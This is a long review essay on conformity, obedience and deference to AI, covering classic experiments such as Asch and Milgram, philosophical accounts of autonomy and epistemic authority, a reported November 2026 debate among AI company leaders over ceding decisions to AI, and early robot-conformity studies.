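# Obedience and conformity to AI: do people keep their own judgement?

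## Conformity, obedience and advice: the terms and the measures

People can weigh an AI system's answer or instruction, adopt it unexamined or refuse it. Psychologists studied these responses to other people for decades before machines could hold a conversation. AI researchers have adopted much of their vocabulary and many of their procedures, sometimes replacing a human actor with a robot. Conformity means changing an answer or action to match that of others without being ordered to. Obedience means doing what an authority orders, even when one would not otherwise do it. Deference means adopting an answer because someone else gave it, rather than because one sees the reasons for it. A patient who takes a tablet on a doctor's word is deferring, usually wisely. But some deference may undermine people's autonomy, which means governing their beliefs and actions by their own judgement, though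 philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires.

### Conformity to a wrong majority

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) gave social psychology its usual measure of conformity. Asch placed one male student in a classroom with others, usually seven to nine, and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line, which differed from the correct length by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The student sat next to last, so he heard nearly all of them before answering. Nobody argued with him or feigned surprise if he disagreed. The 123 students who faced a majority erred on 36.8% of those 12 rounds, compared with 0.7% for a group of 37 students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's.

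Students varied widely around that average. On those twelve rounds, about a quarter of them never gave a wrong answer, slightly more than a quarter went along with the group at least eight times, and nearly two thirds of all answers were correct. Asch stressed how often students resisted the group as much as how often they yielded.

"Conformity rate" can also mean either the share of answers that conformed or the share of people who yielded at least once. The 36.8% is a share of answers, whereas 76% of the students yielded at least once. The term still causes confusion. For the same Bosnian replication, *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) gives 35%, the share of answers, while *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) gives 59%, the share of people who yielded at least once.

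Later experiments mostly found a smaller effect. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments from 17 countries and found an average error rate of 29%, or 25% for those that kept strictly to the 1956 lines and used live confederates. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries where people tend to put the group's goals before their own. Franzen and Mader still found 33% errors when they repeated the experiment with students in Bern in 2021. The rate was 25% among students who earned one Swiss franc for each right answer, but a franc is too little to show what a serious stake would do. Franzen and Mader also asked the students five political questions. On average, the share who said yes was 38 percentage points higher when the confederates said yes than when they said no. On whether trade unions should have more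 power, the shares were 72% and 29%.

The line experiment measures how often someone in a group will publicly repeat the others' unanimous answer, one that people almost never give alone. It does not show why they repeat it.

### Two reasons for yielding

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard named the two main reasons people conform, and psychologists still use their terms. In informational influence, people yield because they take others' answers as evidence of what is true. In normative influence, they yield to gain approval or to avoid the discomfort of disagreeing. Asch had heard both reasons in his interviews. A student who had yielded ten times said, "It was more pleasant to agree than to disagree." Another, who had made five errors, said, "I felt they must be right and I must be wrong."

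To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard changed the setting. Their students judged 36 sets of lines, and on 24 of these the supposed fellow participants gave a wrong answer. Face to face with three confederates, students made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the majority. In separate booths, where they pressed a button and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel, they made 5.92. Another group sat in the same booths but heard that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. They averaged 12.47 errors, more than half of the possible 24. Seven of these fifteen students said, unprompted, that they felt an obligation to the others.

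The errors that remained in the booths look like informational influence, since the other students could not tell who had dissented. But Deutsch and Gerard conceded that many students had not understood that their answers were anonymous, which weakens this inference. Committing to an answer first also had a large effect. When students in the face-to-face setting wrote down their answer before hearing anyone else's, errors dropped from 7.08 to 1.67. In the booths, even writing it on a pad that the student then wiped clean reduced errors from 5.92 to 3.90.

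In an early remark about machines, the same article considers someone who judges which of two lines is longer and then learns that a trusted instrument disagrees. That person may well change their mind, but Deutsch and Gerard thought this could hardly be called normative influence "except in the most indirect sense". If they were right, a machine should influence people through information and hardly at all through their wish to please.

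Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, found that pattern in a simple task. Sixty participants marked where a dot had appeared on a screen, rated their confidence and saw a partner's estimate. On half the rounds, they could then revise their own. They believed that some partners were people and others computers, but the researchers had simulated them all. The less confident participants were, the further they moved towards the partner's estimate, whether they thought the partner was a person or a computer. They also moved further towards a partner they thought was human if that partner had just moved towards them, but they did not do this with a computer. The computer only placed dots, however, and people might well be more sociable towards a system that converses, praises and objects.

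Compliance is agreeing in public while keeping one's own view, and acceptance is coming to hold the other view oneself. Psychologists usually trace compliance to normative influence and acceptance to informational influence, and they separate the two by letting people answer in private (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018, *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*). In one of Asch's own variants, the confederates spoke aloud but the student could answer in private, and conformity fell from 43% to 12.5%, still far above the 1% among people who had heard no one. In a later experiment, it fell from 58% to 33%.

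Bond and Smith found no significant difference between experiments in which the majority learned the participant's answer and those in which it did not. However, only 14 of their 133 experiments kept the answer private, and a comparison between separate experiments also reflects any other differences between them. Experiments that varied only privacy deserve more weight. Sowden and colleagues had 21 women each judge shades of grey, speaking some answers and typing others, and found both compliance and acceptance in the same people.

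### Obedience to orders

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, used explicit commands instead of the silent pressure of a group. He recruited 40 men from New Haven and the surrounding towns for what he called a study of memory and learning. Each man acted as "teacher" and was told to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving one switch higher each time, from 15 volts to 450. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. He pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, and gave no answers after that. When a teacher balked, the experimenter went through four scripted replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

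Milgram scored each man by the highest shock he gave before refusing to continue. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 continued to the maximum of 450. Fourteen psychology students who read a description of the procedure had predicted, on average, that 1.2% would reach the maximum.

The familiar claim that two thirds of people obey comes from one version of Milgram's experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of his variants, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% gave the highest shock. When the experimenter left and the teacher had to carry on alone, 9 of 40 gave it. When two fellow teachers (both accomplices) refused to continue, 4 of 40 did. When the participant only read out the questions and someone else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 continued to the highest shock. The most useful variant for interpretation let teachers choose the shock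 level themselves, and 1 of 40 chose the highest. It serves as a control, like the students who judged lines alone, because it shows how people behave without orders.

Researchers still disagree about why the men went on. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* reviews several explanations, including reluctance to defy authority openly, surprise at the situation and a tendency to continue what one has begun. Researchers also disagree about what "obedience" means. Under the definition in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, a person obeys only when a legitimate authority demands something that seems immoral to them, and they feel the conflict but comply anyway. Milgram's sweating, trembling teachers fit that definition, but an office worker who carries out a sensible instruction does not. A researcher studying obedience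 in this narrow sense therefore has to find an order that people would rather refuse.

Haslam and colleagues also note that attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results, and that archival work has found troubling differences between Milgram's published procedure and what his staff did. Any obedience rate from a laboratory is also hard to interpret because people come there to cooperate. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that 27 of about 800 volunteers (3.3%) refused in one researcher's later work on coercive orders, which included orders to give real shocks. The rate is probably that low partly because of what volunteers think they signed up for, and it would be a poor predictor of behaviour in a hospital or an office.

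### How far advice moves people

Most dealings with AI involve neither a hostile majority nor an order. Someone has a rough idea, receives a suggestion and settles on an answer. Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure the effect as the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

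Suppose a woman guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, an adviser says 160, and she settles on 130. She has moved 30 of a possible 60, so the weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 100 and 1 if she had adopted 160. A final answer of 90 would give a negative weight, because she would have moved away from the advice. If the adviser had also said 100, the formula would divide by zero, so the round would have no score even if the agreement made her more confident. Mahmoodi and colleagues used the same ratio, with distances in degrees around a circle.

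Groups that respond to advice differently can have the same average on this measure. The mean may be 0.5 because everyone moved halfway towards the advice, or because half the group adopted it fully and half ignored it.

The best weight for advice depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the person. If neither errs systematically in one direction and their errors are independent, the blend with the smallest expected squared error gives the advice a weight of *p*² / (*p*² + *a*²), where *p* is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the person's error and *a* that of the adviser's. The woman with the jar gave the advice a weight of 0.5, which is exactly right if she and the adviser are equally accurate. If the adviser's typical error is half of hers, the best weight is 0.8 and her weight was too low. If it is twice hers, the best weight is 0.2 and her weight was too high.

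### Why a high following rate proves little

For questions with a right and a wrong answer, advice can end in four ways.

| | The person follows it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Sound reliance | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Sound override |

An override is any rejection of the AI's answer after seeing it, so it may be a rescue or a blunder.

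Suppose an adviser answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and two people each follow 90 of its answers. The first follows all the right answers and rejects all the wrong ones. The second rejects 10 answers at random, and so can expect to follow 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones. Both have a following rate of 90%, but the gap between how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice is 100 percentage points for the first person and, on average, zero for the second.

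Someone who follows all 100 of an adviser's answers may still be judging well. Suppose the adviser gets 90 right, she would get 60 right alone, and she can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Following every answer is then sensible, despite the ten errors, because picking and choosing would lower her score. It stops being sensible if the adviser's accuracy falls to 50% and she has had the chance to notice. People can therefore adjust their deference to the reliability of each answer or to the adviser's general record, and a researcher has to vary one or the other to find out whether they do either.

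In the line experiment, the majority was wrong on every round that counted, so yielding could only count as an error. Outside the laboratory, eight people who look at the same object and agree are nearly always right. Deutsch and Gerard remarked that a man with his eyes shut might safely stake his life on their verdict. But the students in the experiment had their eyes open, so yielding is hard to defend when a student could see that the majority was wrong.

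### What each kind of evidence can establish

Experiments on group pressure and wrong advice are good at establishing cause, because the researcher controls what the group or adviser says and can compare participants with people who heard nothing. They do not measure how often such situations arise in ordinary life, and if all the advice is wrong, they do not measure how much the same people gain by trusting good advice. Experiments with orders show what people will do under instruction in a setting they entered willingly, but they need a comparison group that receives no orders before the result counts as obedience. On moral questions, which have no agreed answers, a researcher can measure how far advice shifts people's verdicts but cannot classify the shifts as overreliance or sound reliance without taking a side.

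Surveys record what people say about taking advice from a machine, which may be a poor guide to what they do when one contradicts them. Records of decisions by officials or doctors involve real stakes, which laboratory studies lack. But they seldom include what the person would have decided without the machine, so a high rate of agreement may mean that people defer to it, or that they are competent and would have reached the same answer alone. Tests of remedies, such as asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, can show that a remedy changes how often people follow advice. If it reduces how often they follow right and wrong advice by the same amount, it has made them more resistant to advice without making them better at judging it.

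## Philosophical accounts of when deference leaves a person autonomous

A person who always follows a reliable adviser may get more answers right than someone who follows the advice only sometimes, but without judging any of them herself. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes her less autonomous. Some think she must understand the reasons for an answer for it to be her own. Others think it is enough that she had good grounds for trusting the adviser, or that she would stand by the arrangement if she thought it over. Most of them had states, priests and doctors in mind, but much of what they wrote also applies to AI.

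### Kant and Wolff on judging for oneself

Kant criticised people who can think for themselves but find it easier not to. In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), he defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance, and held that it is a person's own fault when the cause is a lack of courage rather than of understanding. He imagined a man who says "I need not think, so long as I can pay" because he has a book to understand things for him, a spiritual adviser to have a conscience for him and a doctor to judge his diet.

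Kant's definition covers someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into an essay, because they aren't using their own understanding. It also covers someone who works through a problem only in the steps the chatbot sets. That person is using their understanding, but under direction, and Kant wanted people to use it without direction.

Kant accepted some forms of obedience, though. He wrote that an officer on duty must carry out his orders and a citizen must pay his taxes, so long as both remain free to criticise the orders and the taxes in public. He even allowed a man to put off enlightening himself for a while, but not to give it up for good, and above all not on behalf of others. He argued that if a church assembly swore to keep its doctrines unchanged for ever, the oath would be void, because it would stop the next generation from correcting the mistakes of this one.

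Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, set a much stricter standard. He defined authority as the right to command and to be obeyed, so a gunman has power over his victim but no authority. To obey, in Wolff's sense, is to do what someone tells you to do "because he tells you to do it". A passenger on a sinking ship who follows the captain's orders only because confusion would lead to deaths is not obeying him, because she would follow another passenger's orders if everyone were listening to that passenger instead.

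Wolff argued that autonomous people may do what others tell them, but never because they were told to. They may take advice if they decide for themselves whether it is good. He compared a mathematician, who learns from colleagues by following a proof he did not think of and recognising that it is valid, with people who learn from an explorer by believing his account of places they cannot see. Wolff thought that only the mathematician's way is compatible with autonomy about what one ought to do. Since a state demands that its subjects obey the law because it is the law, he concluded that no state has legitimate authority over an autonomous person.

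By this standard, much ordinary AI use involves some loss of autonomy. A user who reads a chatbot's argument and sees that it holds has learned as the mathematician does, but one who takes its word on whether two drugs interact has learned as people learn from the explorer. Wolff drew this contrast for moral obligations, where philosophers separately dispute whether deference is ever acceptable. But he applied the same idea to medicine, writing that he gave up his autonomy over his health when he put himself in his doctor's hands.

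Wolff also thought it was reasonable to give up autonomy in this way, and wondered whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to. But if autonomy is a person's primary obligation, as he held, and sensible people routinely give it up to their doctors, then either the obligation is easy to override or his account of autonomy is too demanding.

### Raz's reply: acting better on one's own reasons

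The legal philosopher Joseph Raz took the second view. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asked what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He answered that an authority gains its legitimacy by serving the people under it, a view he called the service conception and had set out most fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

Suppose two business partners cannot agree on how to split the proceeds of a sale and ask an arbitrator to decide.

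1. The partners already have reasons that bear on the split, such as what each put in and what they promised each other. The arbitrator should decide on those reasons and not on her own interests. Raz called this the dependence thesis.
2. Her decision has authority over them if they are likely to act better on those reasons by following it than by each acting on his own view. This is the normal justification thesis.
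3. Once she has decided, her decision takes the place of the reasons she weighed. This is pre-emption. In the passage that Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, Raz wrote that such a decision "is not just another reason to be added to the others".

The third step is the contentious one. Raz defends it by arguing that the arbitrator has already taken the partners' reasons into account, so a partner who weighs them again is counting them twice. There is also an argument from results. If a man follows a better judge only when he agrees with her on reflection, he does exactly as well as he would have done alone. To benefit from her better judgement, he must sometimes follow her when he thinks she is wrong.

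Pre-emption limits only which reasons people act on, so they may still think about the matter as much as they like. *The Service Conception* points out that Raz did not mean to exclude reasons for doing what the authority requires. He also made room for authorities whose clear mistakes do not bind anyone, and he distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see the mistake without redoing the sum. If the total is instead out by thousands, people might find the mistake only by adding everything up again. People can reject an answer because of a clear mistake and still let the authority's judgement replace theirs on everything else.

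Raz added a further condition, which matters a great deal for AI. No one has authority over a person's decision when it is more important that the person makes it themselves than that they make it well. A matchmaker with an excellent record might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but that would not give him authority over whom she marries.

*The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) sets Raz's position directly against Wolff's. Raz's follower still uses her judgement to decide whom to follow and on what subjects. Wolff could reply that she still does particular things because someone told her to, which is what he meant by forfeiting autonomy. To that extent, they differ over what is valuable. Wolff cared about who makes the final decision, while Raz cared mostly about how well people act on the reasons they have. Raz's account fits ordinary life better,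 since hardly anyone thinks a patient is less in charge of her life because she takes the right antibiotic on a doctor's advice.

Other critics accept that following an expert can be sensible but deny that this gives the expert authority. Darwall argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that the normal justification thesis supplies "reasons of the wrong kind". A driver may reach the airport sooner if she follows her navigation app without question, but it does not follow that the app has a right to her obedience or that she wrongs anyone by turning off early. Himma makes the same objection in the title of his article. The objection has force against commands but much less against advice, because an adviser claims no right to be obeyed. If it succeeds, an AI system could be accurate enough that its answers are always worth following and still lack the standing to issue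 orders.

Some legal philosophers, including Stephen Perry, object to pre-emption itself. They think the reasons Raz describes as excluded still count, but the authority's word outweighs them. For most decisions, it makes no difference which description is right. It matters when the opposing reasons are unusually strong, because on Perry's view they could outweigh the authority's word, whereas on Raz's view the person should not weigh them at all.

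### Zagzebski on belief and Dworkin on choosing to defer

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extends Raz's account of authority from action to belief. A person is justified in treating someone as an authority on a question if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what he believes than by working it out herself. His belief should then replace her own reasons. Zagzebski also offers a version in which the person judges that a belief she takes from the authority is more likely to survive her own later scrutiny than one she forms alone.

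Zagzebski argues from self-trust that deferring to others can leave people in charge of their own minds. Nobody can check their own faculties without using them, so anyone who believes anything already trusts faculties they cannot prove reliable. If a woman trusts herself because she is careful and wants the truth, she has the same reason to trust others with those qualities, and more reason if they are better at finding the truth. If she refused, she would be favouring her own faculties merely because they are hers.

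This part of the argument applies poorly to machines, because it depends on recognising in other people the qualities one relies on in oneself. The simpler part, about being more likely to reach the truth, requires only a good track record. Extending the argument from action to belief is also a problem. An arbitrator's ruling changes what the partners ought to do, but a doctor's opinion does not change whether the patient is ill. The opinion is evidence, which people normally add to the evidence they already have.

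In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and habits and to accept or change them in light of one's deeper values. People have or lack this capacity over long stretches of their lives, so a single decision rarely shows whether someone has it. When Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, he temporarily gave up control of his movements to get what he wanted on reflection. On this view, a man who hands his tax return to an accountant because he would rather spend the weekend with his children is still governing his own life.

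Dworkin required that the reflection be the person's own, so an endorsement produced by someone else's manipulation or deceit does not count. A user who has compared a navigation app with her own sense of direction and decided to let it choose her routes would count as deferring autonomously. A user who has drifted into consulting a chatbot about everything because it flatters him, and has never asked himself whether he should, would not count, even if he had the same following rate as her in an experiment.

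Approval is a less reliable sign of autonomy in the long run. After years of deferring, a person may go on approving of the arrangement because she can no longer do the work herself and has nothing to compare it with. Her approval might be sincere and still be a poor guide to the arrangement's merits. Dworkin's emphasis on the capacity to change course helps explain the problem, because she has lost the ability to act on any second thoughts. But it also means that nobody can judge her autonomy from what she says about it today.

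### Can an AI system be an epistemic authority?

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks Zagzebski's question about machines. He borrows his definition of an epistemic authority from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. An authority is someone who is in a substantially better position than another person to reach the truth about some subject, who is able and prepared to help, and whom that person correctly recognises as such. Authority in this sense is relative to the other person, so a nurse may be an authority for a patient but not for a surgeon.

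Lange thinks some AI systems qualify as authorities. They give useful information, they outperform people in narrow fields such as reading medical scans, and the gap between system and user resembles the gap between expert and layperson. One objection is that an authority needs beliefs and the ability to explain its reasons, which current systems may lack. Lange replies that it seems intuitively clear that AI systems already serve as authorities, so accounts that require beliefs must be wrong. This reply will not persuade people who lack that intuition, including several philosophers.

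*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate they are, and so rejects the idea that their expertise could oblige people to rely on them. Others, including Kerasidou and Kerasidou in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, have asked what a medical system can be said to "know", which is a different question from how often its output is right.

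Boisseau (2026) criticized the popular analogy between AI systems and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026) replied in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that he had misunderstood its purpose. They argue that people who draw the analogy need to show only that an AI system can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They regard AI as a new kind of case in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

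Even if Boisseau is right that AI systems are only instruments, the argument for deferring to a better record still holds. Deutsch and Gerard imagined someone who doubts their eyes because a trusted instrument disagrees, and that can be reasonable whether or not the instrument has beliefs. But people challenge an instrument's answer differently from an expert's. They can check an instrument's error rate and whether they are using it on the kind of object it was built for. They can also ask an expert why she thinks so, hold her to her reply and blame her if she was careless. A chatbot will give reasons when asked, but those reasons may not be what led to its answer.

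Authority may come in degrees. Bracker and van Woudenberg propose a graded account of it, and Jäger's definition already suggests one, because one person can be in a slightly or vastly better position than another. A system might then have a great deal of authority for a layperson about common skin conditions, a little for a dermatologist, and none for either about whether the patient can live with the scar.

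### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Lange grants that some AI systems are authorities and asks how people should treat their output. He applies Zagzebski's view to machines and calls the result *AI pre-emptionism*. On this view, a user who recognises a system as an authority in some field should let its output replace her own reasons for and against the answer. The view is appealing because, if the system has a record of being reliably more accurate than she is, any compromise between its answer and her own will tend to pull her away from the truth. Lange adds that some systems are free of human fatigue and bias, and that they work without social or economic pressure. That last point is true of the software at best, because the companies that build it and decide how it behaves are under plenty of economic pressure.

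Lange then argues that three standard objections to pre-emption become worse when the authority is a machine.

The first concern is uncritical deference. No authority has considered everything, and a layperson sometimes knows a relevant fact that the expert doesn't. She can often tell when a human expert is unaware of it. But if an AI system has an impressive record and doesn't show its reasoning, she may assume it has already accounted for whatever she knows, and so not mention it.

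The second problem is entrenchment. Jennifer Lackey had objected that pre-emption traps people in bad communities, because someone who grows up trusting a corrupt authority and has set aside her own reasons on its word has no way left to discover that it is corrupt. Lange thinks AI makes this harder to escape, because automated systems also select what people see. People can catch a human authority in a contradiction, notice a bias or see him hesitate. According to Lange, AI systems lack these signs of failure, since they show no hesitation or self-doubt and give no access to their reasoning.

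That description fits an image classifier better than a current chatbot, which constantly hedges and explains its answers at length. But a similar worry applies to chatbots, because hedges are useful warnings only if they appear more often when the answer is wrong, and a chatbot may explain a false answer as fluently as a true one.

Lange's remaining objection is that pre-emption removes people's own grounds for belief without replacing them. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an opaque system's diagnosis is left with only the system's record as a reason for what she believes about the patient. If the diagnosis came from a human colleague, she could usually reconstruct some of the reasons for it, because both went through similar training.

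In place of pre-emption, Lange proposes a total evidence view, on which an AI system's output is one reason, often a very weighty one, that the user combines with her own. In practice, he suggests, she should defer by default and hold back, or think again, in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
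- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it;
- she has reasons of her own that it plausibly did not consider.

Lange argues that, on this account, specialists will keep more of their skill because they have to watch for cases the system can't handle. The need for someone to notice those cases also gives a reason to keep people in charge that doesn't depend on morals or politics. He considers it rational, rather than backward, for a user to distrust a system with no proven record. He admits that the standard is demanding and that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, though closely audited medical imaging tools come close.

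The rule is closer to pre-emption than its name suggests, because the user defers in all but four situations. The first three are mostly grounds for doubting the source. A defender of pre-emption can accept these, since nobody thinks people should defer to an authority they have reason to think unreliable. Only the fourth lets the user weigh their own evidence about the question. Arithmetic can partly settle whether it should.

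### A doctor who disagrees with the AI

A doctor has to judge whether a lump is malignant. She is right in 70% of such cases. An AI system that reads the scan is right in 90%, for malignant and benign lumps alike, and its mistakes are independent of hers. She thinks the lump is benign, but the system classifies it as malignant.

Exactly one of them is right. Where *a* is the system's accuracy and *p* is the doctor's, the chance that it is the system is

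*a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p*]

In 1,000 such cases, only the system would be right in 270, and only the doctor would be right in 70. They would give the same answer in the other 660. So when they disagree, the system is right in 270 cases out of 340, or 79%.

If the doctor has only her own track record and the system's to go on, she should adopt the system's answer every time, on both the pre-emption and total evidence views. The two views differ on how confident she should be. Under pre-emption, the system's output replaces her own opinion, so she would be 90% confident whether or not she had agreed with it. But she should be 79% confident when they disagree and 95% when they agree, because her opinion is still evidence even when she doesn't adopt it.

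Now suppose she has also found an old record, which the system never had, showing that the lump has not changed in ten years. She is 95% sure that the lump is benign, and she is well calibrated, meaning she is right in 95% of the cases where she feels this sure. Putting 0.95 into the formula in place of 0.7 gives the system's answer a 32% chance of being correct, so she should keep her own. Under these assumptions, she should keep her own answer whenever her calibrated confidence is higher than the system's accuracy.

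This is a problem for strict pre-emption, which would have her set aside the old record because the system is generally better than she is. Raz's exception for clear mistakes does not obviously solve the problem, because the system's answer doesn't look wrong in itself, and she can tell that it probably is wrong only by weighing her own evidence.

She can also keep her answer while taking the system's output into account. Before she saw that output, she put the chance of malignancy at 5%. Afterwards it is 32%, so she should still think the lump is probably benign but order a biopsy, because sending the patient home at that risk would be reckless. This is easy to explain on the total evidence view, but hard to explain on a view that allows only deferring or not deferring.

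The defender of pre-emption can still reasonably reply that people are often surer than they should be. Suppose the doctor feels 95% sure in a fifth of her cases, and the system is right 90% of the time both in those cases and in the rest. If her confidence is accurate, trusting herself in that fifth and following the system otherwise will make her right 91% of the time, against 90% if she always followed it. But if she is right in only 80% of the cases where she feels so sure, her overall accuracy falls to 88%. She cannot know which result to expect without a record of how her past overrides turned out, and anyone who lacks such a record may well do better by always following the system.

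These figures also assume that the doctor's and the system's errors are independent. If she learned to read scans from the system, she will tend to repeat its mistakes. Suppose both are wrong in 80 of the 1,000 cases instead of 30, while each remains as accurate overall. The system is then right in 92% of their disagreements, an even higher share than before. When they agree, they are right only 89% of the time, so her second opinion no longer adds reassurance.

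So the numbers support total evidence as an account of what an ideal reasoner would believe, and they give some support to pre-emption as a rule for people who don't know how good their own judgement is. Neither result settles whether the doctor is autonomous.

A doctor who accepts a correct diagnosis from an AI system without seeing why it is correct has a true belief but no understanding, so she cannot explain the diagnosis to her patient or recognise the next case herself. Kant made this complaint about deference, and Wolff made the same point with his example of the mathematician. The doctor also remains responsible for the treatment plan she signs, since Wolff insisted that people who submit to someone else's will are still answerable for what they do. Philosophers disagree about whether the belief is her own. Zagzebski and Dworkin would say that it can be, if she chose her adviser conscientiously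 or would endorse the arrangement on reflection, while Wolff would say that she has given up her judgement on this point, perhaps wisely. Raising the system's accuracy from 90% to 99% would make her right more often but would not resolve this disagreement.

### The dispute among AI company leaders in November 2026

In late November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies began arguing publicly about the same question for whole societies. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her sources said some employees expected people to transfer authority safely and thought that in many cases they should.

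The reasoning she describes is very nearly Raz's normal justification thesis. According to this argument, once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it is irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on keeping control. Supporters give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less if the cars prove safer than human drivers. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI where lives and safety were at stake. But he had also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. Raz's condition about questions that people should decide for themselves allows for such cases.

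Rival executives had been objecting to the idea, without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said: "I want people to have the agency over the future." His colleague Dean Ball had been making a more careful point since October, when he gave a Harvard lecture that he later published as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). Ball, who said the views were his own, claimed that much of the industry expects AI to take increasing control of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in the lecture that people share this view because they find it "inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. Even if they are right that people will defer to AI, that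 does not show that people should.

Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared, in a post that Castro (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He denied wanting people to "surrender human free will" and called the suggestion "absurd". He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that neither efficiency nor security was worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question to the old argument about autocracy, in which faster decisions do not justify giving up self-government. Axios stood by its reporting.

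Amodei also distinguished governing from doing a job. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but held a "mixed" view of letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

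On governance, the two sides barely differ. Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", the same phrase Amodei used. The harder cases lie between governing and doing a job. A system that decides which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed is doing a job, but it is also exercising power over people who did not choose it. Amodei's remark in February about life-critical decisions seems to cover such a case, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Accuracy alone cannot settle such cases because, as Darwall argued against Raz, being better at a decision does not give anyone the right to make it for other people. Amodei's own appeal to legitimacy supports the same conclusion.

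Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman made the company's position more concrete on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, where they wrote that keeping people in control was a reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Most of the November argument was about whether people should defer to AI once it is far ahead of them. A limit of this kind would keep AI from getting so far ahead. On Raz's account, the case for deferring would then be weaker too, because it depends on the authority doing better than the people who follow it.

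## Group-pressure experiments with robots, avatars and AI panels

Since 2014, several research teams have repeated Asch's experiment, or variants of it, with machines as the majority. If Deutsch and Gerard were right that machines influence people mainly through information, a group of robots should sway only people who think robots are competent at the task.

### Robots in the majority's seats

The earliest of these experiments used small scripted robots that could not hold a conversation, so they are now mostly of historical interest. *A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues, 2014) compared robots with human actors and found that people conformed only to the actors. *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. A New Zealand student sat at the end of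 a row and answered after four actors or four Nao robots, 58 cm tall humanoids. Each robot wore its own outfit and spoke in the recorded voice of one of the actors. Of the students, 23 took part with actors, 19 took part with robots, and another 36 did one of the tasks alone.

The students matched lines and gave the past tense of English verbs. The majority chose the wrong line on all 30 rounds that counted and put "-ed" on every verb, producing forms such as "runned". Half the items were ambiguous, either because people working alone often misjudged the lines or because speakers use both forms of the verb, as with "dived" and "dove". On verbs with only one accepted form, students used "-ed" 6% of the time alone, 11% with robots and 27% with actors. On the ambiguous verbs, the figures were 39%, 43% and 59%. The actors therefore added about 20 percentage points in each case, while the robots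 added only 4 or 5, and the difference between working with robots and working alone was not significant. On the clear lines, students were wrong 2% of the time alone and 1% with robots. Nineteen people are too few to rule out a small effect, but the robots clearly had less influence than the actors, who gave the same answers in the same voices.

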